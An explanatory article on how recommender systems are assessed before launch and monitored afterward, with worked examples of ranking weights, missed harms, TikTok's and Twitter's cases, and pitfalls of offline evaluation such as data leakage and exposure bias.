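# What testing a recommender system before launch can miss, and what monitoring after launch can add

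## How recommender systems work and when they are assessed

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for each user, usually by predicting how the user will respond to them. Recommender systems choose the posts in social media feeds, the next song or video on streaming services, and the products an online shop shows a visitor. Unlike a search engine, they don't need a query. One platform may run several. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) lists separate systems for the main feed, the sidebar, account suggestions and advertisements.

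Companies revise their recommender systems often and test the revisions before releasing them to all users. The tests find many faults but miss others. Knowing what happens between a user opening an app and seeing the first video helps explain why.

### From the full catalogue to one screen

Platforms keep most of their code private, but the general design is known. In *How Platform Recommenders Work*, Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022) drew on company blog posts, papers by platform employees, journalism and leaked documents to identify the stages that recommenders have in common. Automated moderation removes items that break the platform's rules. Candidate generation then cuts what remains, potentially millions of items, to about 500 that might interest the user. This step has to be fast, so it is crude. Where people follow accounts, it may collect recent posts from those accounts; elsewhere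 it may run a small, fast approximation of the model that later ranks the items. On YouTube, according to Google's *Recommendation systems overview*, candidate generation reduces billions of videos to hundreds or thousands, and the rest are never scored, even those that would have scored well.

Ranking comes next. For every candidate, machine-learning models estimate how likely the user is to like it, comment on it, share it and so on. Engineers train these models on records of past behaviour. A formula, which some platforms call the value model, multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

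score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(comment) + w₃ × P(share) + …

The probabilities are predictions, and the weights reflect how much the company thinks a like or a comment is worth. X (2026) has published code for its "For You" feed, which uses this form with fifteen predicted actions. The weights are positive for likes, reposts and shares, and negative for blocks, mutes and reports.

Such recorded behaviour (clicks, watch time, comments, shares) is usually called engagement. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) defines it as behaviour "thought to correlate with value" to the user, the platform or someone else. The correlation can fail, which is one reason platforms add other terms to the formula. Thorburn and colleagues mention, for example, penalties for posts that are probably low-quality news or come from ad farms.

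The formula scores each item on its own, so the top of the list can be ten versions of one story. Re-ranking deals with that by comparing the items with one another. For instance, X lowers the scores of further posts by an author who is already in the list.

Some companies have begun to merge these stages, but the older description is still accurate enough to reason with. *Gryphon-v2* (2026) replaces the whole cascade with a single model, though a ranking module inside that model still sets the final order. *Multi-Decoder OneRec* (2026) reports that on the short-video app Kwai in Brazil, 57% of impressions come from candidates supplied by a generative model, with ranking and re-ranking following as before.

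### A heavier weight for comments

Imagine a short-video app with 20 million users whose managers plan to give comments more weight in the ranking. The videos stay the same, and so do the prediction models. Suppose the formula gives a finished video a weight of 1, a like 2 and a comment 4, and the plan is to raise the 4 to 8. For one user, two candidates might look like this:

| Video | P(finish) | P(like) | P(comment) | Score at comment weight 4 | Score at comment weight 8 |
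|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking lesson | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Quarrel over a parking space | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The feed now shows the video of the quarrel first, although the predictions for both videos have not changed. With these probabilities, that video ranks first whenever the comment weight is above 5.

The plan makes some sense, because writing a comment takes more effort than tapping a heart, and Moehring and colleagues count long comments among the more deliberate actions on a platform. But they also class comments as an ambiguous signal, because people comment on things they dislike as well as things they like, and the 0.05 in the table covers both kinds of comment.

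Real platforms make such adjustments. *Action-Aware Generative Sequence Modeling for Short Video Recommendation* (2026) describes a short-video app whose engineers raised the scores of videos that a user would probably like near the end of watching or just after following the creator. They tested the new system for a month on groups of tens of millions of daily users. Retention rose by about 0.162%, which they estimated meant roughly a million more users a day. Small rates of harm can also affect many people, so on the imaginary app, a problem that affects one user in a thousand affects 20,000 people.

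### The feedback loop

Once the new weight is live, it changes the behaviour that the app logs. More users see the quarrel, some of them comment, and at the next retraining those comments count as evidence of what people respond to. This is a feedback loop, in which recommendations shape behaviour and that behaviour trains the next version of the recommender. The logs therefore record what people did with the items an earlier version showed them, not what they would have picked from the whole catalogue.

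Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, simulated the feedback loop between a recommender and its users, starting from real shopping histories on Amazon and listening histories on Last.fm. Simulated users chose from the recommender's list with a fixed probability, called the adoption rate, and otherwise chose independently. At the end of each period, the researchers retrained the recommender on the resulting choices. When they compared only the end states, each person's consumption seemed more varied at higher adoption rates. But when they held the rate fixed and followed users over time, each person's consumption became less varied, with every recommender they tried and in both datasets.

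These choices were simulated, modelled on 1,021 shoppers and 366 listeners, so they are weak evidence about any particular app. But they do show how measuring an ongoing process only once can mislead.

### The usual order of checks

Checks on a new recommender tend to start with the cheap, low-risk ones. *Multistakeholder Impacts of Profile Portability in a Recommender Ecosystem* (2026) explains that experiments on stored data carry little risk, while online tests carry considerable risk and need a large user base.

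1. Staff draw up a list of what could go wrong and choose measures for it.
2. They use logged data, meaning records of how users responded to the old system, to estimate how the new one would do.
3. They try the new version on simulated users, or on people they have recruited.
4. In an A/B test, they assign real users at random to the old or the new version and compare outcomes.
5. In a staged rollout, they release the new version to growing shares of users, with a decision at each stage.
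6. Once everybody has it, they monitor: they repeat the important measurements for as long as the system runs.

There is little public documentation of how companies do this. Stray and colleagues, some of whom work on large recommenders, describe a similar sequence from experience but warn that it is not any particular company's procedure. Yan, Harvey and colleagues interviewed 11 practitioners at seven big technology companies in 2022 for *Fairness-in-the-Workflow* (2025) and heard about the same move from offline to online work. One practitioner described it as a loop of validating, testing online and improving, so the numbered list simplifies the practice.

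*Ex ante assessment* means any check a company makes before a system, or a change to it, reaches its full audience. It covers the first five steps, including the A/B test and the rollout, even though real people use the new version during both. *Post-deployment monitoring* means repeated measurement of the system's behaviour and effects after it has reached its full audience.

Other writers divide these stages differently. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards institute NIST, starts the post-deployment period once a system is in "at least partial working operation", which would make an A/B test a post-deployment assessment. Some legal scholars use "ex ante" only for the time before training. *Regulating Algorithms* (Gillis, Nelson and Spiess, 2025) calls the period between training and deployment "ex interim"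 and uses the distinction to examine when regulators should intervene. In its terms, testing a finished model on logged data is an ex interim check.

*Evaluating recommender systems* (Howard, Neudert and colleagues, 2023), a study for the British regulator Ofcom, points out that experiments can show that a design choice caused a change in what users see, while observation and surveys are mostly descriptive. A company that only monitors its metrics after launch may see hostile comments rise and be unable to tell whether the new weight or an election caused the increase. To help separate such causes, it can keep an experiment running after launch. *TGR* (2026) describes how engineers at Tencent ran an A/B test of a new source of candidates, then released it to everyone except one group kept for comparison. The long-term gains were larger and steadier than the short test had indicated, which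 shows that short tests can also underestimate a change's benefits.

### How an error gets past a test

Some tests mislead because they have too little data. If chance puts a few unusually talkative people into one group of an A/B test, the version that group gets looks better at producing comments than it is. This random error does not systematically favor either version, and it shrinks as the sample grows. Quadrupling the number of users halves its typical size.

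A systematic error recurs in one direction or for one group, so more data of the same kind does not remove it. Stray and colleagues give the example of older users who read more slowly than younger ones. Using time spent on an item as a measure of satisfaction will overstate the older users' satisfaction. If older users spend 12 seconds on an item where others spend 8, and like it no better, their satisfaction will be overstated by 50% whether the sample is a thousand people or ten million. With ten million, the result will also look very precise.

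Testing can miss a systematic error because people react differently in uncontrolled use. Suppose volunteers try the comment-heavy feed for two weeks, watching videos that creators made under the old ranking. After launch, creators notice that videos with many comments reach more people, and they start to end each clip with a question that is sure to start an argument. Moehring and colleagues note that creators already ask followers for likes or direct messages because they believe the algorithm rewards it. The trial may have measured its volunteers' behaviour accurately, but that behaviour stopped being typical once creators changed their videos.

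The practitioners whom Yan and colleagues interviewed knew this difficulty. "It is really hard to predict users' behaviors," one said. The researchers argue that a recommender's results depend on what its users do, so testing one requires some model of user behaviour, not just the past data that might suffice for an ordinary prediction task. Eleven interviews, all about fairness, are a narrow base, but this argument does not depend on the number of interviews. Rao and colleagues, writing about AI systems generally but mostly with generative ones in mind, similarly conclude that controlled testing environments cannot account for the dynamics of real use.

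The other possibility is that people behave just as they did in the test, but the test has a blind spot, which is a kind of error it cannot reveal because its data, measures or participants do not cover it. Suppose the heavier weight brings more hostile comments, but only in Portuguese, and the app's detector of hostile comments works only in English. The detected count of hostile comments would stay flat even if the A/B test ran for a year.

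An assessment can miss a harm that nobody has listed as a risk, because unlisted harms usually aren't measured. In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had not adequately assessed how features such as infinite scroll, autoplay and its highly personalised recommender could harm users' physical and mental wellbeing (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). If the finding is right, good results on the measures TikTok did choose would offer little reassurance.

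A company also cannot check everything. One of Yan and colleagues' interviewees reported being unable to look through thousands of user groups to make sure the system treated them fairly. Others described searching deployed systems for "hidden" unfairness that they had not anticipated. In a typical project, the practitioners started with fairness measures from earlier work but ended up writing more than five new ones.

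The two causes need different remedies. The imaginary company could permanently fix its blind spot for Portuguese by building a detector before launch. But no detector can find argumentative questions that creators have not started asking, and an A/B test on a small share of the audience gives creators little reason to start. To learn about those questions, the company has to either forecast how creators will react or release the change and keep measuring.

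## Choosing which harms and which measures to test

Before replaying logs or running experiments, staff have to decide what would count as a bad result. They list the harms a change might cause, identify who would be exposed to each, choose a measure for each harm, and set the result that would stop the launch.

Meßmer and Degeling (2023), in *Auditing Recommender Systems*, propose making the first two decisions concrete by breaking an abstract risk, such as harm to mental wellbeing, into scenarios. Each scenario names an affected person, a harm, the part of the platform involved and the wider consequence. In their example, the ranking of a social media timeline shows a young adult in a personal crisis far too much content about self-harm, and mental health crises among young adults become more common. A test could disprove this scenario, but not the abstract risk. They also advise assessors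 to develop several measurements for a scenario before picking one, and to consider involving representatives of the people affected as well as developers and lawyers.

The imaginary short-video app, whose managers want to raise the weight of a comment from 4 to 8, might use the following plan. The plan's thresholds are invented.

| Possible harm | Who is exposed | Measure | Result that stops the launch |
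|---|---|---|---|
| More abuse in the comments | People who comment, by language | Share of a random sample of comments that reviewers label hostile | A rise of more than 5% in any language |
| Feeds that fill up with quarrels | Viewers who often comment | Share of viewers who get more than 20 quarrels in 100 videos | A rise of more than half a percentage point |
| Quieter creators lose their audience | Makers of tutorials and music | Views per new video | A fall of more than 10% |

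A company can fill in every cell of such a table and still miss the harm that occurs.

### Harms and groups missing from the list

Companies tend to build their lists of harms from what they already have, such as content rules and the teams that enforce them. *Measuring Risk* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026) compared the risk assessments that Meta and TikTok published in the EU with internal documents from American lawsuits. It found that Meta's 2025 assessments of Facebook and Instagram used 22 "problem areas" that match how the company organises its teams, and did not clearly connect product design to risk. Liberties and EPD, two European civil society groups, also complained that Meta relied on its Community Standards and so focused on rule-breaking. They found the Facebook and Instagram reports nearly identical, although the two platforms have different users and kinds of posts.

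It is reasonable to start from the rules when choosing which harms to test, since most rules exist because something went wrong before. But this leaves out harms that break no rule, such as a feed with too much of something that is acceptable in small amounts.

Tests can also leave out whole groups of people. Yan and colleagues point out that a recommender team has to consider creators as well as viewers, and that their interests can conflict. They cite earlier research suggesting that adjusting a system to give some creators more exposure can also bring them harassment from people outside their usual audience. A test that measures only viewers' satisfaction would not detect this. On the imaginary app, the man filmed quarrelling over a parking space may not have an account, and if he doesn't, no user metric covers him.

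Some of these gaps have more to do with incentives than with a failure to think of the right harms or measures. The people Yan and colleagues interviewed struggled to find time for fairness work. Yan and colleagues also cite studies suggesting that companies may avoid fairness assessments the law does not require, for fear that finding a problem would increase their liability.

### Measures that track something else

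Most of what an assessor cares about, such as distress or regret, leaves no direct record. The assessor therefore uses a proxy measure, a quantity that is easy to record and should track the one of interest. Whether the proxy does track it can depend on which change to the recommender is being tested.

Meßmer and Degeling describe how Facebook added emoji reactions, including an angry face, to its like button in 2016. Facebook gave an emoji five times the weight of a like in ranking because it seemed to be a better sign of attention. It may well have been, but an angry reaction then raised a post's score as much as a loving one, and critics blamed the weighting for spreading misinformation and violent content. Facebook eventually reversed the weighting, and according to Meßmer and Degeling, users then received less problematic content.

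Proxies for safety can fail in the same way. A company can easily count how many videos moderators removed or how many people switched on a filter, but both counts measure the company's activity and may provide little information about what users went on to see.

### TikTok's evidence about repeated videos

TikTok's 2025 risk assessment, which EU law requires, shows how a company can list the right harm but choose a poor measure for it. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) reviews the assessment. TikTok uses the term "Concentrated Content" for repeated exposure to similar videos. It acknowledges that recommendations based on past engagement may narrow what a person sees, and that repeated viewing may harm wellbeing even when every video follows the rules. It considers the risks to minors and adults separately.

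TikTok's main remedy, which it calls dispersion, uses models to avoid recommending a run of similar videos on certain themes. Chapman and Steinberg list some of these themes, including mental health narratives and borderline extreme dieting.

TikTok then gives a single set of ratings to a broad risk category that also includes extended use and social comparison. It rates severity as medium-high and probability as "likely". It rates overall risk as medium-high before safeguards and medium after them. A reader cannot tell from these ratings how much of the improvement TikTok attributes to dispersion, or whether teenagers benefited as much as adults.

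TikTok supports the lower rating by citing the number of videos it removed after user reports. Chapman and Steinberg quote the figures for the third quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025, when TikTok removed 20,766 videos under its suicide and self-harm policy and 57,325 under its policy on dangerous activities and challenges. Isola objects that dispersion deals with videos that TikTok permits. The number of removed videos doesn't measure whether a user still gets five permitted ones in a row on the same theme.

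The objection seems right, and even a better content measure could fail. Suppose 1,000 people each watch 100 videos, and 5% of all views go to permitted videos about sadness. Everyone might see five of them, or 50 people might see nothing else while the other 950 see none. In both cases there is nothing to remove, and the prevalence of these videos (their share of all views) is 5%. Telling the two cases apart requires counting how many of these videos each person sees.

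The other figures in the assessment don't fill this gap. TikTok reports that 2,619,937 users in the EU had filtered hashtags or keywords as of March 2025, but Chapman and Steinberg note that this doesn't show whether the filters work. TikTok also doesn't state how much repetition its dispersion models allow, so there is no threshold to compare a result with.

TikTok could have measured repetition in users' feeds. According to *Blackburn, Blumenthal Press TikTok for Intentionally Withholding Safety Features From Children*, the company announced in December 2021 that it was testing ways to avoid recommending clusters of similar content. The senators' letter also describes an internal TikTok review, reported by Bloomberg, of the 7,563 videos that a 16-year-old boy viewed in the two weeks before he died by suicide. The reviewers reportedly found themes such as sadness or personal struggles in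 73% of them. One person's history cannot show how common such feeds are or what caused his death, but a similar count for a random sample of users would have tested TikTok's rating.

On 6 November 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok had broken the Digital Services Act. The finding concerns both how TikTok assessed the risk of "rabbit holes" and what it did to reduce that risk (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, 2026). Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*, reports that investigators analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists, and deliberately looked only at videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules. They concluded that dispersion was ineffective and that tapping "not interested" stopped working after a while. The officials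 accepted that TikTok had identified some of these risks itself, but said it had not analysed them properly. They are keeping their testing methods secret so that platforms cannot game them, which also makes the result hard for outsiders to check.

The finding is preliminary, and TikTok can examine the evidence and reply in writing. If the Commission confirms the breach, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of its annual worldwide turnover. TikTok has rejected the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate" (Euronews, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed*, 2026). A spokesperson also said that TikTok gives users "direct and intuitive control over their content experience" (Bot Mutiny, *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act*, 2026).

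TikTok's feed had already been live for years, so the company could observe how people used it and did not have to predict this. The weakness that Isola identified is therefore a poor choice of measure, not a limit of testing before launch. Monitoring that relied on the same removal counts would have the same weakness.

### Averages that hide a minority

A company can choose a good measure and still lose the information by averaging it. Suppose a new ranking makes 99% of users 1% better off, on some measure of satisfaction, and makes the other 1% of users 30% worse off. The average change is

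0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × (−30%) = 0.99% − 0.30% = +0.69%

A report that included only this average would recommend the launch. With 20 million users, the 1% who lose are 200,000 people, and their loss could grow to 99% before the average fell to zero.

Computing the result separately for each group, by age or language for example, can reveal losses that the overall average hides, but only if the company records the characteristic that matters. If the users who lose are spread evenly across ages and languages, every group's average rises by the same 0.69%. People recovering from an eating disorder could be missed this way, since no app has, or should have, a reliable list of them. Splitting the data into more groups also produces more false positives. If staff compare 1,000 groups at the conventional 5% significance level, about 50 will show a difference by chance even if the change does nothing.

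Another remedy is to look at the whole range of outcomes. The second row of the table, for example, shows the share of viewers who get more than 20 quarrels in 100 videos. This measure requires a judgement about how much is too much, but not a list of vulnerable people. However, each person in an experiment gets either the old version or the new one, so staff can't observe how the change affects any individual. They can see that the most exposed tenth of one group saw more quarrels than the most exposed tenth of the other. But if some people's exposure rises while other people's falls by the same amount, the two groups' ranges can look identical.

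TikTok's heaviest users can spend far more time on the app than its average user. Chapman and Steinberg cite an internal analysis in which users whom TikTok predicted to be under 15 spent an average of 1.74 hours a day on the app. In another internal chart, at least a tenth of 13- to 17-year-olds spent more than four hours. The documents are largely undated and come mostly from plaintiffs' filings, and the companies say they have not yet had a full opportunity to answer. Still, the documents indicate that TikTok could examine heavy use separately.

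The same documents contain an unusually clear threshold. Chapman and Steinberg report that TikTok's leadership initially required its tools for limiting screen time to reduce usage by no more than 5%. For a teenager who spends 242 minutes a day on the app, the limit would be 12 minutes. A plaintiffs' expert found that the tools cut minors' use by about 10 minutes on weekdays and 15 at weekends in one A/B test.

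Companies often call such limits guardrail metrics, and they can choose what the limits protect. This one protected usage, so a tool that helped heavy users cut their usage by a fifth would have failed the check, even if they were glad of the help. A safety threshold would instead have required a minimum reduction among the heaviest users before the company could describe the tool as a safeguard.

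Staff should also fix the threshold before they see any results. After months of work on a feature, a 6% rise in hostile comments can start to seem tolerable, but accepting it is harder to justify if they have already set the threshold at 5%. Choosing that threshold is a value judgement that data can't settle, so the people who gain from the launch shouldn't be the only ones who choose it.

### Twitter's image cropper

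Twitter's image-cropping algorithm is an older case in which a company did list a harm and test for it before launch. The algorithm chose which part of a picture appeared in a post's preview, not which posts people saw, so it was not a recommender. But like a recommender, it scored the options and showed the highest-scoring one. From 2018, Twitter used a model to predict where people would look first in a picture, and centred the preview on the point with the highest score.

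In September 2020, Twitter users began posting tall images with a white man's face at one end and a Black man's at the other. In a widely shared example, the preview showed Senator Mitch McConnell and left out Barack Obama, whichever was at the top. Twitter replied that it had tested the model for bias before release and found no evidence of racial or gender bias.

The following month, in a post titled *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come*, Twitter's Parag Agrawal and Dantley Davis described the company's initial analysis. Staff had put two faces from different groups into one image, in random order, and recorded which face the model scored higher. They did this 200 times for each pairing: white and Black, white and Indian, white and Asian, male and female. Agrawal and Davis still maintained that the analyses had shown no bias, but conceded that the company should have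 anticipated the potential for harm when designing the product.

*Image Cropping on Twitter*, a larger 2021 study by Twitter researchers Kyra Yee, Uthaipon Tantipongpipat and Shubhanshu Mishra, paired photographs of celebrities and did find disparities. Compared with an even split, the model favoured women over men by 8 percentage points and white people over Black people by 4. The gap in favour of white people was 7 points among women and 2 among men, so the combined figure of 4 understated the disparity for Black women.

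The first analysis may have missed this partly because its sample was too small. With 200 pairs and no bias, chance alone will put one group's share of wins between about 43% and 57% in 19 tests out of 20, so a true share of 54% would usually go unnoticed. With 2,400 pairs, the range narrows to 48% to 52%. If sample size was the reason, the company chose a reasonable measure but stopped too early, and more data of the same kind would have revealed the problem.

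Users had also complained that the model cropped pictures of women to show their bodies, but the researchers found little evidence of this. In each group, about 3% of images had a crop centred somewhere other than the head, often on something like the number on a sports shirt. Public complaints helped Twitter choose which harms to test for, but the company still had to measure whether they occurred.

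Yee and her colleagues also showed how the design enlarged small differences. If one face scores 0.51 and the other 0.50, the first gets the preview every time. A ranking does the same when a screen has room for only one video, as in the choice between the cooking lesson and the quarrel on the imaginary app.

The researchers recommended giving users control over the crop rather than adjusting the model until the numbers were equal. Even if the split were equal, a Black user who is cut out of his own photograph would have reason to object, and a statistical measure of parity does not capture that. In May 2021 Twitter began showing pictures of standard proportions uncropped in its mobile apps.

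### Looking for errors nobody listed

Twitter then invited outsiders to look for harms its staff had not considered. In August 2021, at the hacker conference DEF CON, it released the cropping model's code and offered prizes of up to $3,500. The winner, Bogdan Kulynych, generated artificial faces and altered them step by step to raise the model's score, which tended to make them younger, slimmer and lighter-skinned. Another entrant, Roya Pakzad, found that the model favoured Latin script over Arabic script. The company's first analysis had compared results by race and gender, so it could not have revealed a preference for youth or Latin script.

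Josh Attenberg, Panos Ipeirotis and Foster Provost developed a more systematic version of this idea in *Beat the Machine* (2015) to find cases where a model is confident and wrong. Ordinary checks rarely find these cases because companies tend to send human reviewers the ones the model is unsure about. The researchers asked people to find examples that would fool a classifier and paid them in proportion to the size of its error, so confident mistakes earned the most and examples the model handled well earned next to nothing. People found more errors this way than standard methods did, and many of the errors formed coherent clusters that the model had missed.

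The company behind the imaginary app could pay a bonus to people who write plainly hostile comments that its detector scores as friendly. A Portuguese speaker would earn the bonus within minutes, and the company would learn before launch that its detector misses hostility in Portuguese.

Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues automated part of the search in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2017). Their method groups similar cases about which a model is confident and has a person label a few from each group. If the labels reveal many errors in a group, the method samples more from it. In their example, a model trained on pictures of black dogs and of white and brown cats confidently labels white dogs as cats. Once a reviewer has found one or two white dogs, the method looks for more.

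Both methods need somebody who can recognise an error on sight. It is easy to tell whether a comment is an insult or a picture shows a dog. It is much harder to judge a feed, where each video may be harmless on its own but a hundred similar ones may not be. Both methods also miss errors where nobody searches. For example, an error involving Portuguese comments stays hidden if no Portuguese speaker joins the contest or if the stored data contain no Portuguese comments.

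The results of a bounty also don't show how common a problem is. Because people went looking for hostile comments that fooled the detector, the fifty they found might be half of all hostile comments or a tiny fraction. To estimate the rate, staff need a random sample. If reviewers check the feeds of 1,000 randomly chosen users and find nothing wrong, the true rate of bad feeds could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level. On an app with 20 million users, that is about 60,000 people. The estimate also covers only the kinds of harm the reviewers knew how to recognise.

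## Testing on records of past behaviour

Offline evaluation means judging a new recommender on records of how users responded to an older one. No user has to see the new version, so staff can try dozens of candidates in a week and discard most of them. In the most common kind of test, they hide part of the record from the new model and check how well the model predicts it. On the imaginary short-video app, the steps might be these:

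1. Staff take three months of logs. Each row gives a user, a video, a time and what the user did.
2. They choose a cutoff date and set aside every row after it.
3. They train the new model on the earlier rows only.
4. For each user, the model ranks the videos that the user had not seen by the cutoff.
5. Staff look up where the videos that the user went on to finish appear in this ranking.

They then score the result, often with recall@20, the share of the hidden videos that the model put in its top 20. If a user finished five videos after the cutoff and two of them are in the model's top 20, recall@20 for that user is 40%.

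A high score means that the model can predict what people did, which is not quite what a recommender is for. Hidasi and Czapp (2023), in *Widespread Flaws in Offline Evaluation of Recommender Systems*, point out that a perfect predictor would recommend the items users would have found on their own. They still think testing on past records is useful, because skill at predicting behaviour loosely correlates with live performance.

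### Hiding the right part of the log

Suppose a song goes viral on the app on 10 June. If staff hold back random rows for testing instead of the latest ones, the model may train on rows from 12 June and then be tested on what people watched on the 11th. It will do well because its training data already show which song went viral. Time leakage occurs when a model learns from information that it could not have had when making the prediction, as in this example.

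A popular method called leave-one-out hides each user's last interaction and tests whether the model can predict it. This keeps each person's history in order, but people's last interactions fall on different dates. If one user left the app in April, the model predicts her last video using what everyone else watched in May. *SplitLight* (2026) reports that this kind of leakage affects 89% of the hidden interactions when researchers split Diginetica, a public dataset, this way.

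Academic researchers often use leaky splits. *Time to Split* (Gusak, Volodkevich and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 75 conference papers on recommenders that predict a user's next item and found that 77.3% used a form of leave-one-out. *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (Mancino, Di Fazio and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 517 recommender papers of all kinds. Random splits accounted for 57% of the combinations of paper and dataset it examined.

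With leakage, a model doesn't have to cope with changing tastes. Hidasi and Czapp argue that this helps some algorithms more than others, which would make comparisons between models less reliable. Gusak and colleagues found that the choice of data split can change which model scores highest.

A single cutoff date for everyone prevents this. The benchmark in *Yambda-5B* (2025) also leaves a 30-minute gap after the cutoff, to imitate the delay between training a model and deploying it, and then tests on one day of data.

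Other flaws are harder to spot. Hidasi and Czapp found that many ratings in MovieLens10M, a widely used film dataset, share a timestamp with another rating by the same user, and that the file lists films by ID number. Two people who rated the same three films in different orders can therefore have identical histories in the dataset, in an order neither followed. When the researchers removed the part of a model that reads the order of events, the model's recall on this dataset fell by about a quarter, apparently because it had learned the order in which the file was sorted.

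Some teams also save computing time by ranking the hidden item against a small random sample instead of the whole catalogue. This can make a poor model look good. Suppose a model ranks the hidden video 1,000th out of 100,000, too far down for users to see it. Against 100 randomly chosen videos, it would typically come second, because only about one in a hundred videos ranks above it. LinkedIn's engineers avoid a related mistake by scoring their feed ranker on every post in the evaluation data, including those that users ignored. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (2026) reports that dropping some of the ignored posts inflated the offline accuracy and weakened its link with live results.

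### What the old recommender chose to show

Even if a team fixes all of those flaws, its log may still contain only what the old recommender showed. This distortion, called exposure bias, favours new models that imitate the old one.

Jdidou (2026), in *Learning the Platform, Not the Learner*, tested how well imitation works on eight public datasets from educational platforms, where teachers or software often decide which exercise comes next. He compared recommenders that use a learner's whole history with simple rules that use only the learner's last activity. The best simple rule reached 81% to 100% of the highest accuracy of any method, with a median of 95%. On Junyi Academy, a mathematics site, the methods predicted exercises learners chose themselves less than half as well as exercises the site suggested.

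Jdidou then simulated learners whose needs he knew. Once the platform decided most of the learners' steps, a recommender that knew those needs perfectly scored worse offline than recommenders that copied the platform. A school assigns more than a video app does, so the 95% figure probably doesn't apply to feeds. The same effect should still occur there, because a feed also decides what comes next.

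### Reweighting the log

If the old system made some choices at random and recorded the probabilities, staff can correct for part of this bias. The standard tool is the inverse-propensity estimator. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, write it in essentially this form:

estimate = (1/n) × Σ reward × (new system's probability of showing the item ÷ old system's probability of showing it)

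The sum runs over all n rows of the log. The reward might be 1 for a click and 0 for no click. If the new system would show an item five times as often as the old one did, each click on that item counts five times.

Take a system with three items. The old version shows item A 90% of the time, B 10% and C never. People click on A 5% of the time and on B 8%, so the old version earns 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 8% = 5.3%. The new version would show A 20% of the time, B 50% and C 30%. A log of 10,000 displays would look like this, leaving chance aside:

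| Item | Displays in the log | Clicks | Weight | Weighted clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9,000 | 450 | 0.20 ÷ 0.90 = 0.22 | 100 |
| B | 1,000 | 80 | 0.50 ÷ 0.10 = 5 | 400 |
| C | 0 | 0 | none | 0 |

The estimate is 500 ÷ 10,000 = 5.0%, so the new version looks worse than the old one. But the estimator counts C's clicks as zero only because nobody had a chance to click on it. The new version's true rate is 5.0% plus 0.3 times C's click rate, which is higher than the old version's 5.3% whenever people click on C more than 1% of the time. If C were as good as A, the true rate would be 6.5%.

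The estimator is right on average only if, for each kind of user, the old system sometimes showed every item that the new one would show. Sachdeva and colleagues call this coverage condition "full support". They prove that when it fails, the bias equals the reward that the new system would have earned on the items the old one never showed. More data doesn't remove this bias, so the estimate from a log of ten billion displays would still be 5.0%.

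Testers can at least detect the problem by averaging the weights. With full coverage the average is 1, but here it is 0.9 × 0.22 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.7, because 30% of the new version's choices are missing from the log. A common variant of the estimator divides by this average and returns 7.1%. That is the correct figure for a system that shows A and B in the new proportions and never shows C. Using it for the system the company plans to launch means guessing that C will do as well as the mixture of A and B.

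Sachdeva and colleagues compare three ways to train a new system when the old one never showed some items. Engineers can forbid those items, guess their rewards from similar cases, or favour systems that rarely choose them. The third method worked particularly well in their experiments. Forbidding the items rules out any improvement that depends on them, and the guessed rewards can be wrong.

Many rankings involve no randomness, so the condition fails in almost every case. On the imaginary app, the old formula always put the cooking lesson above the parking quarrel for one user, so the company can't tell from the log how she would have reacted to seeing the quarrel first. To find out, it would have to randomize the order of some feeds and record the probabilities it used, which is already a small experiment on users.

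The estimate is also unreliable when the old system rarely showed an item. If it had shown B once in every thousand displays, each click on B would get a weight of 500. A log of 10,000 displays would contain about ten of B, and the estimate would be about 1% with no clicks on B, 6% with one and 11% with two. Engineers often cap the weights to reduce this variation, but doing so introduces some bias.

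The problem gets worse as the list gets longer. There are roughly 9 × 10²⁶ ways to fill ten places from 500 candidates, so an old feed and a new one will almost never match exactly. Hidasi and Czapp conclude that these methods do not yet scale to the number of choices a real recommender makes. Engineers therefore simplify, for example by considering one position at a time.

### Offline results against live ones

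Offline tests predict a system's behaviour more accurately than people's responses to it. *Deep-learning Causal Retrieval Optimization for Efficient e-commerce Distribution in Pinterest* (2026) describes how Pinterest engineers replayed logged requests to predict what would happen if the app looked for shopping items less often. When they ran the change live, the replay's prediction was almost exact for the number of items displayed, which follows directly from the system's decision. Its predictions for clicks were noisier but got the direction right. The engineers used the replay to choose a setting and live experiments to validate it.

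The same would hold for the heavier comment weight. Staff could rescore last month's candidates with the new formula and count how many feeds would open with a quarrel. But they would have to guess how many of those viewers would enjoy it, argue or leave.

LinkedIn's engineers also used replay to check the live system. They scored logged sessions offline and compared the results with the scores the live system had given the same sessions. The scores should have matched, and the mismatches led the engineers to numerous bugs in the live system.

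Which offline measure to trust depends on the outcome the company cares about. Wilm and Normann (2025), in *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*, tested this at the German online shop OTTO. They trained one model with a setting that shifted its emphasis between predicting clicks and predicting orders. For two weeks in 2024, they gave each of five random groups of users a different setting, with about 5.3 million impressions per group, and compared each setting's offline scores with what users did.

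A 1% rise in recall@20 was associated with a 0.9% rise in the click rate, but also with a 0.2% fall in the share of clicks that led to an order. Another offline measure, order density, is the proportion of clicked items in the model's top 20 that the customer also ordered, and it predicted that share better. Recall@20 multiplied by order density was a good predictor of units sold.

A team that looked only at recall would have judged clicks correctly but misjudged orders per click. The experiment covered many impressions but compared only five settings of one model in one shop, so it can't show that recall@20 would correctly rank two models of different design. The estimate for order density is also imprecise, since a 1% rise might go with a rise of anywhere from 0.3% to 2.2% in orders per click.

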